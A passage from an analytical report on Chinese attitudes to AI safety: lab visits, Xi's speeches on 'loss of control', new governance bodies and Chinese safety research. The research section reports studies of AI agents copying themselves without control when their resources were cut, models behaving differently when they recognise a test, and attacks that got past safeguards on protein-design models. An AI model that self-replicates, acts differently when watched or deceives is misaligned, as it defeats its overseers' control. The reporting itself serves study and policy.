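The researchers' confidence in the government is also hard to reconcile with what Colville heard about the regulator, the CAC. Someone told him in a late-night conversation that it was taking a fairly hands-off approach so that the industry could develop. He suspects that companies still have "primary responsibility" for information security, as an early CAC regulation provided, and he argues that the burden of safety falls on them in practice. If the government relies on companies while their engineers rely on the government, it could turn out that no one takes responsibility for the most serious dangers.

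One late-night remark doesn't prove that this is happening, and some companies do help make the rules. A reporter for the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, toured laboratories, companies and think tanks in Shanghai and Hangzhou in the summer of 2026 for *What a visit to China's AI labs reveals about the battle* (2026). An industry representative told her of heated debates in AI standards meetings. Yao Xu, who helps run a Fudan University think tank, said that officials consult companies before drafting rules.

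This deference has an advantage for international cooperation, because engineers who think safety is the state's responsibility would probably accept limits that Beijing imposed, whatever they thought of superintelligence. But they are unlikely to press Beijing to impose any. Colville believes that all the major laboratories side with the NDRC, which wants AI to spread quickly, even though they need the CAC's permission to operate. He says companies in the industry assume they should do as much as they can before they get "a tap on the shoulder".

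### A question about open release

Colville describes an exchange in which he could not easily tell a personal opinion from an official one. A well-respected Chinese expert on AI policy told his group about a concern among the country's safety researchers that any ordinary individual could now drive progress in frontier models, which companies had once controlled. Chinese companies have contributed to this by releasing very large open-weight models, so Colville asked directly whether the expert was concerned about open source. After a brief pause, the expert said "no" and explained that open source helps poorer countries develop.

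Colville thought this echoed the official position. A person could sincerely hold both views, though, so the pause does not necessarily mean that the expert was hiding a real worry. Dai Jiarun, an assistant professor at Fudan University who co-founded a frontier safety laboratory, told the South China Morning Post that openness was not fundamental to AI risk. He thought that what a model could do, how much it cost to deploy and what it had access to mattered more. He pointed out that large open-weight models need expensive computers, and that criminals can exploit a powerful closed model through its paid service. His argument is reasonable, but it leaves out the fact that nobody can recall an open model after release.

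The policy expert offered no such argument, so the group learned only that the expert would not criticise open release in front of foreigners. Colville heard more in private, where he gathered that it would be a problem if people with bad intentions got hold of a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos. He could not find out whether a Chinese company would release such a model openly, or with what safeguards.

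### What hosts and visitors wanted from each other

*The Beijing News* covered the tour and, by Colville's account, suggested it had proved to foreign experts that China was capable of breakthroughs. The newspaper quoted an anonymous source whom the visitors had met while assessing Chinese companies. Leaving aside the top American companies, this person said, "our experience in technical practice is ahead of these visiting scholars". The source called the exchange a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas, and hoped the exposure would persuade companies such as Apple and Walmart to adopt them.

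Lambert told Shao that the group got in because Chinese companies were courting Western audiences, and that the companies would say yes only to "the right researchers". Two to four communications or operations staff typically sat in on a meeting, with up to five at Alibaba, and some researchers had their managers in the room. When critics objected to how Lambert had conducted the visit, he asked how anyone could expect to get access without being nice.

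Such meetings discourage awkward questions. Xu writes that some conference rooms made the group look like foreign dignitaries, and that they avoided challenging their hosts about smuggled chips because they did not want to be "naughty guests". Colville had little opportunity to ask how companies dealt with the CAC. Conversations over pizza or in hotel lobbies were more relaxed, but Xu presents what he heard as composite observations without saying which laboratory each came from, so readers cannot tell how many researchers told the group that safety was the government's job. Colville adds that the visitors usually met only a few people at each company, who may not have been typical.

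The accounts are also less independent than they look, because the travellers sat in many of the same meetings and helped each other write about them. For example, Wang commented on Colville's first draft, and Xu reminded him of the details of a crucial conversation. Five similar reports from one tour are therefore much weaker evidence than reports from five separate visits would be. Graylin's later findings at WAIC are stronger corroboration, because he had different contacts and still heard that laboratories gave loss of control little priority.

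Even people on the same tour disagreed about what they had heard. White says that in eight days nobody described agents as tools to replace colleagues, and that he found none of the anxiety about jobs that is common in the United States. Xu heard researchers at several laboratories look forward to AI that could replace them, and Colville met a Moonshot technician who was worried about the job market. Xu's account may be compatible with White's, since researchers can joke about being replaced without wanting others to be replaced, but the technician's worry contradicts White's impression that people in China are not anxious about jobs.

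Some of these differences reflect what the visitors already believed. When a non-technical employee told Colville that open source was in the company's DNA, Colville thought the employee was repeating the government's position. White, whose job is to promote open-source AI, uses the same expression to state his own conclusion about Chinese laboratories. He had known people in the industry for years, spent evenings with researchers and investors, and was due back within weeks to give a talk at Alibaba. Lambert had long suspected that Chinese culture was well suited to catching up with the leaders in AI, and says the trip "crystallized a lot of my beliefs".

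Language also limited what the group could learn. Lambert says about 30 per cent of them spoke Mandarin. According to White, most laboratories combine graduates of Western universities who speak fluent English with people trained in China who mainly speak Chinese, so many of the visitors would have heard more from the English speakers. Those employees are the most likely to follow Western arguments about AI safety. If even they showed little interest in superintelligence, their colleagues were probably no more interested.

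Reports from policy forums have similar weaknesses but are probably biased in the opposite direction. Organisers invite people who will speak on the theme of the event, and Chinese experts at a session on AI safety know that their foreign guests hope to hear concern. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren might have been less hopeful about talks on loss of control if they had spent nine days with model builders in their twenties.

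On either kind of trip, the most informative remarks are those the speaker had little to gain from making. Moonshot's staff had little to gain with American readers by calling safety research overrated, although some of the visitors build open models themselves and may have seemed a sympathetic audience. Graylin's contacts at WAIC had no need to tell an American that they doubted the United States would keep an agreement. Polite support for cooperation is weaker evidence, because any host might offer it.

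### Why both kinds of visitor can be right

Wang's social contract would produce the contrast that visitors found. If the state and the academics it funds are responsible for the hard questions, visitors to universities and think tanks will meet people whose job is to worry about AI, while visitors to companies will meet people whose job is to build it. Either group of visitors can report accurately on the people they met and still be wrong about China as a whole.

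Colville asks how well the statements about AGI by senior computer scientists such as Andrew Yao and Gao Wen represent the businesses driving the technology. Judging by the tour, they do not speak for many engineers. But scientists of their rank can advise the government, which start-up engineers usually cannot do, so their views may have more influence on what Beijing offers in a negotiation. Engineers' views matter more to what happens inside a company when no rule applies.

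Xu also writes that the group wanted to meet core researchers, and many of those they met were interns. Most were doctoral students on placements of one or two years, with full access to their company's data and computing power. Few companies would ask them to decide safety policy. The safety staff White mentions hardly appear in the other accounts.

The South China Morning Post's reporter did meet a safety specialist, Wang Weiqiang, who heads the model safety team at the financial technology company Ant Group. "We govern through development, and develop through governance," he told her, and he pointed to the strict risk controls that finance and medicine require. His slogan sounds like government language, and Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, is an affiliate of Ant. Still, he described safety as part of his company's work, which the young model builders in the spring had rarely done.

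The largest gap in the visitors' evidence is what senior executives think about safety. White had lunch with the founders of MiniMax, but his account of the conversation covers technology, strategy and the difficulties of running a public company. Lambert told Shao he assumed that, at most laboratories, senior leaders the group had not met decided whether to release models openly. If a company has to choose between delaying a product and releasing one it cannot control, the executives' opinions will matter far more than those of the researchers who joked about being replaced.

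## What Chinese leaders and policy experts say in public

The Chinese leaders who could order a company to hold back a dangerous model rarely meet foreign visitors, but they do give speeches. Anyone can check the wording of a speech, unlike that of a private conversation. However, a speech shows the position the government wants people to hear, whether or not its leaders believe it. Policy experts at Chinese universities and think tanks write in more detail, but they cannot make commitments on the state's behalf.

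### From Davos to Shanghai

In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, answered questions about AI from Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, at its meeting in Davos. Ding compared AI to a car on a fast road and said that without control of the brakes "we can't confidently press the accelerator" (China Daily, 2025). He warned that disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted the United Nations to play the central role in making rules, as it had in nuclear safety and biosecurity, according to a summary by the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai (2025). Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, also reports that he promised China would not engage in unrestrained international competition.

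Ding compared AI safety to brakes that let a driver go faster, and Chinese leaders kept to this idea for the rest of 2025. In April, Xi told a Politburo study session that AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and called for self-reliance and an emphasis on practical uses, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). In July, Premier Li Qiang said at WAIC that humanity should always control AI. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) found his main messages very similar to those of the year before. In November, Xi told a summit of Pacific leaders that technologies such as AI were "opening new horizons for humanity" (*Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*, 2025).

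Xi Jinping sounded more worried about AI in 2026. In January he raised loss of control at another Politburo study session, in a discussion of future technologies in general. On 8 July he told a national gathering of scientists that AI's "double-edged sword" effect was becoming more evident. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes the change as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

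Nine days later Xi gave the keynote at WAIC, his first time attending in person. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) has four main points, one of them about risk. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end he said that with AI advancing so quickly, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

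The official English translation of Xi's AI speech makes safety sound like a higher priority than the Chinese does. In English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security", while in Chinese, Xi said that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (safety and security). The sentence on loss of control, however, is more urgent in Chinese. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) translates it more literally, saying that the faster AI develops, "the more promptly" people must improve the measures that prevent loss of control. Xi doesn't call for slowing down in either version, and he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

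Xi began his conclusion with a proverb about a wise man adapting to changes. Sheehan takes it to mean that Xi had described the current plan and might revise it if the technology changed, though he admits he could be over-reading. Xi's treatment of open-weight models fits this interpretation. Sheehan had expected a strong endorsement, since these models are China's biggest selling point abroad, but Xi gave open source only the standard encouragement.

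### Three readings of "loss of control"

Xi did not explain what he meant by loss of control. He could have been worried about AI systems that escape human oversight or about damage to social and political order, or he could have chosen the phrase to impress foreigners.

The passage on human control is the best evidence of a concern about oversight. Sheehan says "always under human control" is the standard Chinese phrase for human control over AI, and believes it first appeared in ethical norms an advisory committee published in 2021. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated it in 2023. The phrase "loss of control" is newer in his speeches. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati calls this his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI, and thinks he probably meant systems that misbehave. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from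 "secondary" risks. Chinese standards-writers use "inherent" for flaws in models and their training data, so he was at least allowing for dangers that come from the technology itself.

But he didn't say how control might be lost, and he didn't mention AI that deceives its testers, improves itself or resists being shut down. Sheehan cautions that Chinese officials also use the phrase for failures in industrial systems. The emergency measures Xi called for could also concern more ordinary problems, since China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with content.

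Concern about AI's effects on society is easier to find in the Party's own commentary. On 15 July, two days before the speech, the Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans") under the pen name Wen Ping (Wen, 2026). Wen asks whether people will give up their own judgement and submit to whatever an algorithm produces, but thinks the deeper danger is that AI will decide who receives information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor challenge its decisions. The essay cites Marx, who saw machines as extensions of human ability, and Confucius, who said that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning that a person should not be limited to one function. The proposed remedies include laws, ethics reviews, accountability for companies and public education.

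Wen does not discuss machines that evade their operators in the essay. Arcesati infers that the Party may be moving towards a wide definition of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. But Wen never uses the phrase "loss of control", so the essay is weak evidence of what Xi meant by it. The essay also fits poorly with the suspicion that "control" is merely a code word for censorship, because people in a democracy could share Wen's fear of systems that nobody can question. Some Western safety researchers worry about people gradually handing decisions to machines, as well as about a machine suddenly escaping.

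State media took a similar line to Wen's after the speech. Xi had asked how humans should get along with thinking machines, and People's Daily (2026) put the question to the scholar Zhu Konglin. Zhu mostly talked about avoiding social tensions and giving the public a stable, predictable way of living alongside AI. Zhu also said that today's systems can produce output that is hard to fully predict, which is closer to the concern about oversight.

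Much of the speech had diplomatic aims. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres with six regional groupings and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Right after calling for human control, he objected to "placing one country's security over that of others", which Sheehan reads as an indirect criticism of the United States. One person at the conference told Fortune (2026) that the speech could be seen as signalling that China would be a reliable partner for the developing world.

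A wish to court poorer countries does not explain the warnings Xi gave at home, to the Politburo in January and to Chinese scientists on 8 July. Loss of control was also not an obvious subject for winning over those countries, which he was mainly offering access to the technology. Sheehan finds it striking that Xi nearly ended the speech on loss of control when so much of it was a pitch to poorer countries and foreign business.

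In these texts, Xi is most likely expressing a broad concern that people could lose authority over AI, either because systems behave unpredictably or because society comes to depend on them. The texts do not show how likely he thinks this is, and nothing in them suggests that he expects a superintelligent system to threaten human survival. American negotiators could quote him to support keeping people in charge of important decisions or early warnings about dangerous failures, but not to support a limit on how capable models may become.

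### What officials do with a speech

A vague sentence from Xi can still have practical effects, because people throughout the Chinese system quote him to advance their own goals. Sheehan says a direct link to Xi's words helps in everything from regulatory fights to major grant applications. A laboratory that studies how models might evade control can now present its work as a response to Xi, and an official who wants stricter testing can do the same.

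Ideas also pass from experts to leaders. The 2021 formula on human control came from a committee of experts who advised the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University. If Sheehan's history of the phrase is right, academics without power of their own supplied words that Xi later adopted.

Commentators took up the July speech within days. CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) followed three days later, and People's Daily ran a numbered series on the questions Xi had posed. The third instalment, Wang's (2026) *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* ("When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?"), discussed students who let AI write their essays and might lose the ability to think independently. The question it addressed was broad enough to include both students' use of AI and the behaviour of frontier models.

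The speech is so broad that it gives limited support to any one cause. Safety researchers can cite its line about loss of control, but a company that wants to release a powerful model openly can cite its encouragement of open source. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, expects policy to become more cautious, with more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may offer. Sheehan is waiting to see how officials interpret the speech and whether they act on it.

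Local governments have their own reasons to respond quickly to guidance from Beijing. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) describes how Shanghai's 2019 plans used WAIC to carry out national AI policy, and treats this as typical of how quickly provinces and cities adopt its guidance. Diplomats also repeat familiar images. Before Trump's visit to China in May 2026, Ambassador Xie Feng said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", sixteen months after Ding had talked about brakes at Davos.

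### A new organisation in Shanghai

China has also put proposals for governing AI into documents and institutions. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at WAIC in July 2025, contains thirteen proposals. Several bear directly on safety, including shared testing platforms with mutual recognition of tests between countries, a global system for sharing information about threats, more research into how models work internally, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. According to Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the plan also includes a promise to help poorer countries with clean power, computing and data centres. Concordia AI points out that the conference issued the plan, rather than the central government directly, and that no agency has public responsibility for carrying it out.

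Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI at the same conference, and Concordia AI thought then that planning was at an early stage. State media listed three goals for the organisation in 2025: to cooperate on innovation, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, and to coordinate governance. A year after the proposal, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was established in Shanghai. Graylin and colleagues count 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy.

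Schaefer sees WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and thinks it could make developing countries dependent on Chinese technology. She thinks it is more attractive than China's earlier attempts at such organisations, because many of these countries cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules they had no part in making. She will not be convinced that it is gaining ground until a broader range of countries joins. Sheehan suspects that China will deliver less on its promises of AI assistance than it did on the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad, because its economy has weakened and its government has less money.

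There are political limits as well. Xi said AI should not undermine the cultural uniqueness of countries. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages to avoid relying on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

A country can want both to govern AI and to gain influence, and any large country that founds an international body probably does. Founding an organisation takes more effort than giving a speech, so WAICO is stronger evidence than a speech that China wants to help write the rules. But it is weak evidence of China's commitment to safety in particular, or of which dangers the rules would address, because a government that cared nothing about loss of control would still have had good reasons to found it. It would be better evidence if WAICO's members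 began to test frontier models and share the results, including results that embarrassed Chinese companies.

### What the policy experts propose and reject

The most specific Chinese proposals for working with the United States come from policy experts. Some of the fullest are in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* by Xiao Qian (2026), *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* by Sun Chenghao (2026), and *Shared safety responsibility* by Cai Cuihong (2026). Xiao and Sun work at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, and Cai is deputy director of a Fudan University centre on AI governance.

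Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarises an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), an old and influential think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. It also summarises an appeal that Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, made at the Munich Security Conference in February. Concordia AI stresses that such views help to shape debate in China but are not government policy.

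| Expert | Would cooperate on | Rejects or doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao | Misuse by criminals and terrorists; testing methods; incident reports; emergency contacts; protecting children | Sweeping agreements; new sanctions just before talks |
| Sun | Human control of nuclear weapons; assessing shared risks, including loss of control; AI for climate and health | A complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems; a US-China "G2"; rushed military talks |
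| Cai | Incident reports; testing methods; crisis communication; nuclear red lines | Standards set by Washington alone; intrusive audits; treating civilian AI as a security threat |
| CICIR | An international governance framework that China and the US would lead | No conditions in Concordia AI's summary |
| Fu Ying | Catastrophic risks from AI | No conditions in Concordia AI's summary |

Xiao's central argument in *Beyond the AI Race* is that when an AI system fails, another government may be unable to tell the failure from an attack. Because AI systems act quickly, that government would have little time to find out, and if it already distrusted its rival, it could retaliate for something nobody intended. This gives each country a reason to help the other understand its accidents, even if they agree on nothing else. In September, she proposed starting with named emergency contacts in the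 relevant agencies and later building a fuller crisis channel.

She would begin the wider talks with misuse by criminals and terrorists. The two governments could agree on which critical infrastructure deserves protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities that neither would accept. She suggests a joint technical group on failures of frontier systems, which would meet regularly to compare tests and release practices. She thinks the least politically sensitive subjects are AI's effects on children, jobs and education.

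Sun wants to build on the 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control nuclear weapons. He would extend it to Britain, France and Russia, and add more detail by breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps and asking what AI could do wrong at each. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, partly because AI might have benefits there, so the two sides would have to negotiate which uses to forbid. He lists loss of control over advanced AI among the dangers that no country can handle alone, but says much less about how to address it.

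Cai's conditions matter most for any future agreement. She supports exchanges on testing methods and a common vocabulary for risk, but says China cannot accept one country's test results as if they were an international standard. She also objects to using safety tests as an excuse for "intrusive audits" that would expose a model's weights, data or main engineering details. An agreement to report incidents could work on those terms, but limits on what companies train would be much harder to verify because inspectors might need some of the information she wants to protect.

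She may not be ruling out inspection. She objects to arrangements in which one country writes the standards and the other submits to them, and she makes reciprocity her first principle. Giving Chinese inspectors the same access to American laboratories that American inspectors would have to Chinese ones would address part of her objection, though American companies would probably oppose this as strongly as Chinese companies would.

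The CICIR essay comes closest to the fears of Western safety researchers. It cites the *International AI Safety Report*, written by an international group of experts, and points to Anthropic's Mythos as evidence of how fast AI is advancing. It warns that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social emergencies. It also argues that only China and the United States can lead the world to an effective framework. Sun and Cai are more careful on this point. Sun denies that cooperation would create a "G2", and Cai says governance cannot become a closed club, which is also the official line towards developing countries. A treaty between the two governments alone would be simpler to negotiate, but Beijing would have to explain it to the countries it has just invited into WAICO.

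Trade disputes come up repeatedly in these proposals. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao asks Washington to stop treating China only as a rival in AI. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Cai's research centre, Fudan CGAIG, calls advanced chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, on condition that the US government received a share of the revenue and that the chips passed through the United States for testing. The centre's analysts say China is unlikely to accept such conditional approval as a substitute for fair market access. If Chinese officials agree, a dispute over chips could stall safety talks.

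Most of these writers published in English, several of them during the week of Trump's visit, so they were trying to influence Americans and had reason to sound cooperative. Criticizing Washington would have carried no risk for them in Beijing. Xiao, a well-placed Chinese expert, also criticized her own government, which is more informative. In September, four months after the two presidents had agreed to talk, she wrote that Beijing "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the renewed dialogue, and that Americans were therefore shaping many of the proposed topics.

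### A list of promising signals

Foreign advocates collect Chinese statements about AI to answer people who think cooperation is hopeless. A prominent example is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI presents the quotations as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI, so it had no reason to include statements that suggest otherwise.

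The list includes a 2023 warning by Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse", but omits Xi's remark about a fine steed galloping fast and steadily. It also includes Xi's appeal for human control of AI but omits the complaint that immediately follows, about countries that overstretch national security. The quotations are genuine, but a reader who saw only these would not learn about that complaint or that Xi wants AI to develop quickly.

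MIRI has corrected an overstatement about Xi's keynote. Its original version, from July, introduced the speech by saying Xi had warned that AI "could escape human control", which is only one possible reading of his words. The October update quotes Xi without that interpretation. It also adds a passage from September 2026 in which China's main AI standards body asks whether self-improving AI might exceed human control. That passage is stronger evidence of concern about oversight than anything in Xi's speech, because the drafters describe how control could be lost.

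The people on the list have very different levels of authority. They include Xi and Li Qiang, but also Zeng Yi, a Beijing scientist who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. None of the officials on the list goes that far, though a hurried reader could mistake Zeng's warning for the Chinese government's position.

MIRI supplies several authentic quotations from Chinese officials about these dangers, and even one is enough to refute the claim that officials never discuss them. Measuring how much the dangers matter to officials would require a set of statements that wasn't chosen to support a particular conclusion, such as every speech on AI by a Politburo member over a year.

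## What Chinese researchers publish, sign and say they believe

Research papers give a less selective picture of Chinese interest in AI safety than a list of quotations, because anyone can count all the papers that meet fixed criteria. Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese papers on the safety of frontier AI. Labenz reported on The Cognitive Revolution that the number of papers had grown from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026.

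At first, Concordia included papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially, but only if the research concerned large models or AI models built for science (Zhou, Ng and Tse, *The State of AI Safety in China*, 2024). This left out many safety papers on smaller models. Concordia also excluded military AI and most work on protecting AI systems from theft or tampering.

Concordia counted an average of 6 AI safety papers a month from Chinese researchers over seven months of 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the next six. Labenz's figure of "a couple" is lower, but Labenz may have been speaking loosely, or Concordia may have revised its figures. If output started at six a month, it has grown eight- to tenfold, though some of that growth could come from a change since 2024 in which papers are counted.

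### How the volume compares

Labenz asked two chatbots for a Western comparison, and they estimated 50 to a few hundred papers a month for the English-speaking countries. *AI safety*, a dataset from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, is a better source. It lists 11,829 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation, and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation. Chinese output grew by 365 per cent over the period and American output by 66 per cent. The American articles had more citations on average, 48.1 against 35.5, but this may be partly because a larger share of the Chinese articles are recent and have had less time to be cited.

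The Georgetown total for China averages about 94 articles a month, far more than Concordia counted in 2023 and 2024. The observatory's staff explain in *How we define AI safety tools* that they wrote their own definition of the field because researchers have no accepted standard for what belongs in it. Concordia's figure for China and Georgetown's figure for the United States therefore measure different things.

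Safety made up about 1 per cent of Chinese AI papers and 5 per cent of American ones from 2017 to 2021, according to Georgetown figures reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. That was before ChatGPT, and the subject has become much more popular since. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which covers three leading machine-learning conferences, puts safety's share of accepted papers from all countries at 0.3 per cent in 2019 and 8.3 per cent in 2026. Safety's share of Chinese papers has probably risen too, but these figures do not show by how much.

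None of these counts measures quality, funding or influence. Zhou, Ng and Tse checked the lead scientists' records for signs of quality and found that in 8 of the 11 main research groups, at least one leader had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a top conference, or ranked among the top 2 per cent of scientists in the field. They acknowledge that such measures are incomplete and out of date. A scientist can also earn these honours for work unrelated to safety.

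Influence is the most doubtful of the three. A university group can publish an excellent test for dangerous behaviour that no company uses, and Graylin and colleagues found that frontier laboratories mostly treat safety as a compliance matter.

### Who writes the papers, and about what

Zhou, Ng and Tse counted a group as important if one of its senior researchers had guided at least three frontier safety papers. Most of the eleven groups that qualified in 2024 were at universities in Beijing and Shanghai, including Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The eleven also included the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the American-owned Microsoft Research Asia, and a ByteDance team whose relevant work came from researchers based in the United States, so some of the work in the database is only loosely Chinese. Tsinghua is the most productive Chinese institution in Georgetown's data, and *Still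 a drop in the bucket*, the observatory's analysis of figures to the end of 2023, ranks it fifth in the world. The other nine in the top ten were American.

In 2024 the most popular subject was alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Few groups worked on interpretability, which means explaining what happens inside a model. Labenz found more interpretability work by 2026, and he thought he could match almost every Chinese paper he looked at with a similar Western one. Examples include a 2024 paper on models that copy themselves and a 2025 paper on models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

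Some of this research deals directly with loss of control. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes an experiment in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory placed AI agents in two situations where copying themselves might seem useful: a sudden rise in demand on the system and a cut in the agent's computing resources. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency to replicate without control. The researchers designed the situations to encourage copying, so the result does not show how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

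Chinese researchers also publish on the dangers of open-weight models, although the policy expert whom Colville questioned would not admit to being concerned about them. A team at South China University of Technology tried to protect such models from people who retrain them for harmful purposes by teaching a model to give harmless, irrelevant answers to dangerous requests. If asked how to make a bomb, for example, the model might explain how to make coffee. An attacker who trained the model to answer such questions properly would then damage its ability to follow instructions of any kind.

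Some of the work is done jointly with American universities. Researchers at Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang University worked with colleagues at Stanford and Princeton to test AI models that design proteins. They used 429 known toxins and viral proteins, and their attacks got past the safeguards up to 70 per cent of the time. Chinese and American scientists were still publishing together in 2025 on a subject as sensitive as biological weapons, despite any barriers to joint research.

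### The 45-degree line

In a speech at WAIC in 2024, Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety should improve in step with capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, a developer who improves both equally moves along a line at 45 degrees. A model below the line is more capable than it is safe. METR had recently published a similar graph, and Zhou may have taken the idea from there, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers.

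The rule is less clear about what a developer should do with a model that is already below the line. Suppose a model scores 60 for capability and 40 for safety. If the rule is about levels, the developer must pause capability work until safety reaches 60. If it is about rates of progress, the developer may go on to 80 for capability and 60 for safety, because both have risen by 20. The gap can then stay at 20 points while the model becomes more powerful. If the line is only a long-term average, the developer can release the model now and promise to catch up on safety later.

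Most Chinese models have this problem. Labenz reports that Concordia has scored 47 frontier models, and that the open-weight ones, mostly Chinese, tend to fall below the line, while the closed ones, mostly American, are on it or slightly above. Chinese companies have kept releasing more capable open models, so they are not following the strict version of the rule.

The two axes have no common unit, so whoever designs the scores also decides where the line falls. A single safety score can also hide serious weaknesses. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. A model could stay on the line by getting better at refusing to help criminals, even if its developers made no progress in keeping it under control.

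Labenz also sees an implication that preparing safeguards for abilities models do not yet have would waste effort. That view is reasonable if capabilities grow gradually. Someone who expects a sudden jump, for example because AI starts to improve itself, would want safety to be well ahead of capabilities before the jump happens.

Zhou's laboratory has published a roadmap to go with the slogan. It starts with training that makes a model behave roughly as intended, then adds tools that let people inspect and correct it, and ends with systems that reflect on their own values. According to the essay on the three researchers, some items on the roadmap, such as reliable supervision of very capable AI, are research goals rather than usable methods. Still, the laboratory is one of the most active safety research organisations in China, and the people and money Zhou has put into the problem are better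 evidence of his concern than the slogan.

### What senior scientists say

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has thought about machines that surpass humans for more than a decade. In 2015 he wrote that a "superbrain" might be less narrow-minded than people, though he admitted he could be too optimistic. In 2023 he signed the American Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Two years later he said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear, meaning they should speed up work on defences instead of slowing AI down. He gave no sign that he regretted signing the letter. His academy has not been a major producer of safety research.

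In 2022 Zhang Bo, who helped to found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, used "loss of control" in a different sense. He said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks are hard to control, and his main worries at the time included biased algorithms and fraud using faked videos. He dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons. On other occasions he has warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress the risks.

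Gao Wen has warned readers inside the Party that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". Zhou, Ng and Tse report that he gave this warning in late 2023, in articles for newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department. He called for AI to be safe, controllable and aligned with human values. Three years later, he told the forum in Hong Kong that development was paramount.

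Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi have also raised their concerns with influential audiences, Yao at CnAISDA's closed meeting and Zeng at the UN Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment traces CnAISDA to worries among a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. It calls Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their standing to bring an idea into government.

Some Americans suspect that such warnings are meant to mislead foreigners. The essay on Huang, Zhou and Zhang disagrees, because they made most of their remarks in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many in speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. This is a strong argument against deliberate deception, but it does not prove that every speaker is deeply worried. The same essay suggests that some scientists may talk about AI safety to join an international class of farsighted experts, and that savvy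 ones avoid contradicting the Party. Huang is harder to suspect of following a trend, because his interest goes back to 2015, long before the subject was fashionable.

### What Chinese scientists have signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have produced the most demanding statements. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western experts agreed on five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross: copying or improving themselves autonomously, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and using deception. The participants also called for governments to require developers to register models above a certain capability level, and for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and governance.

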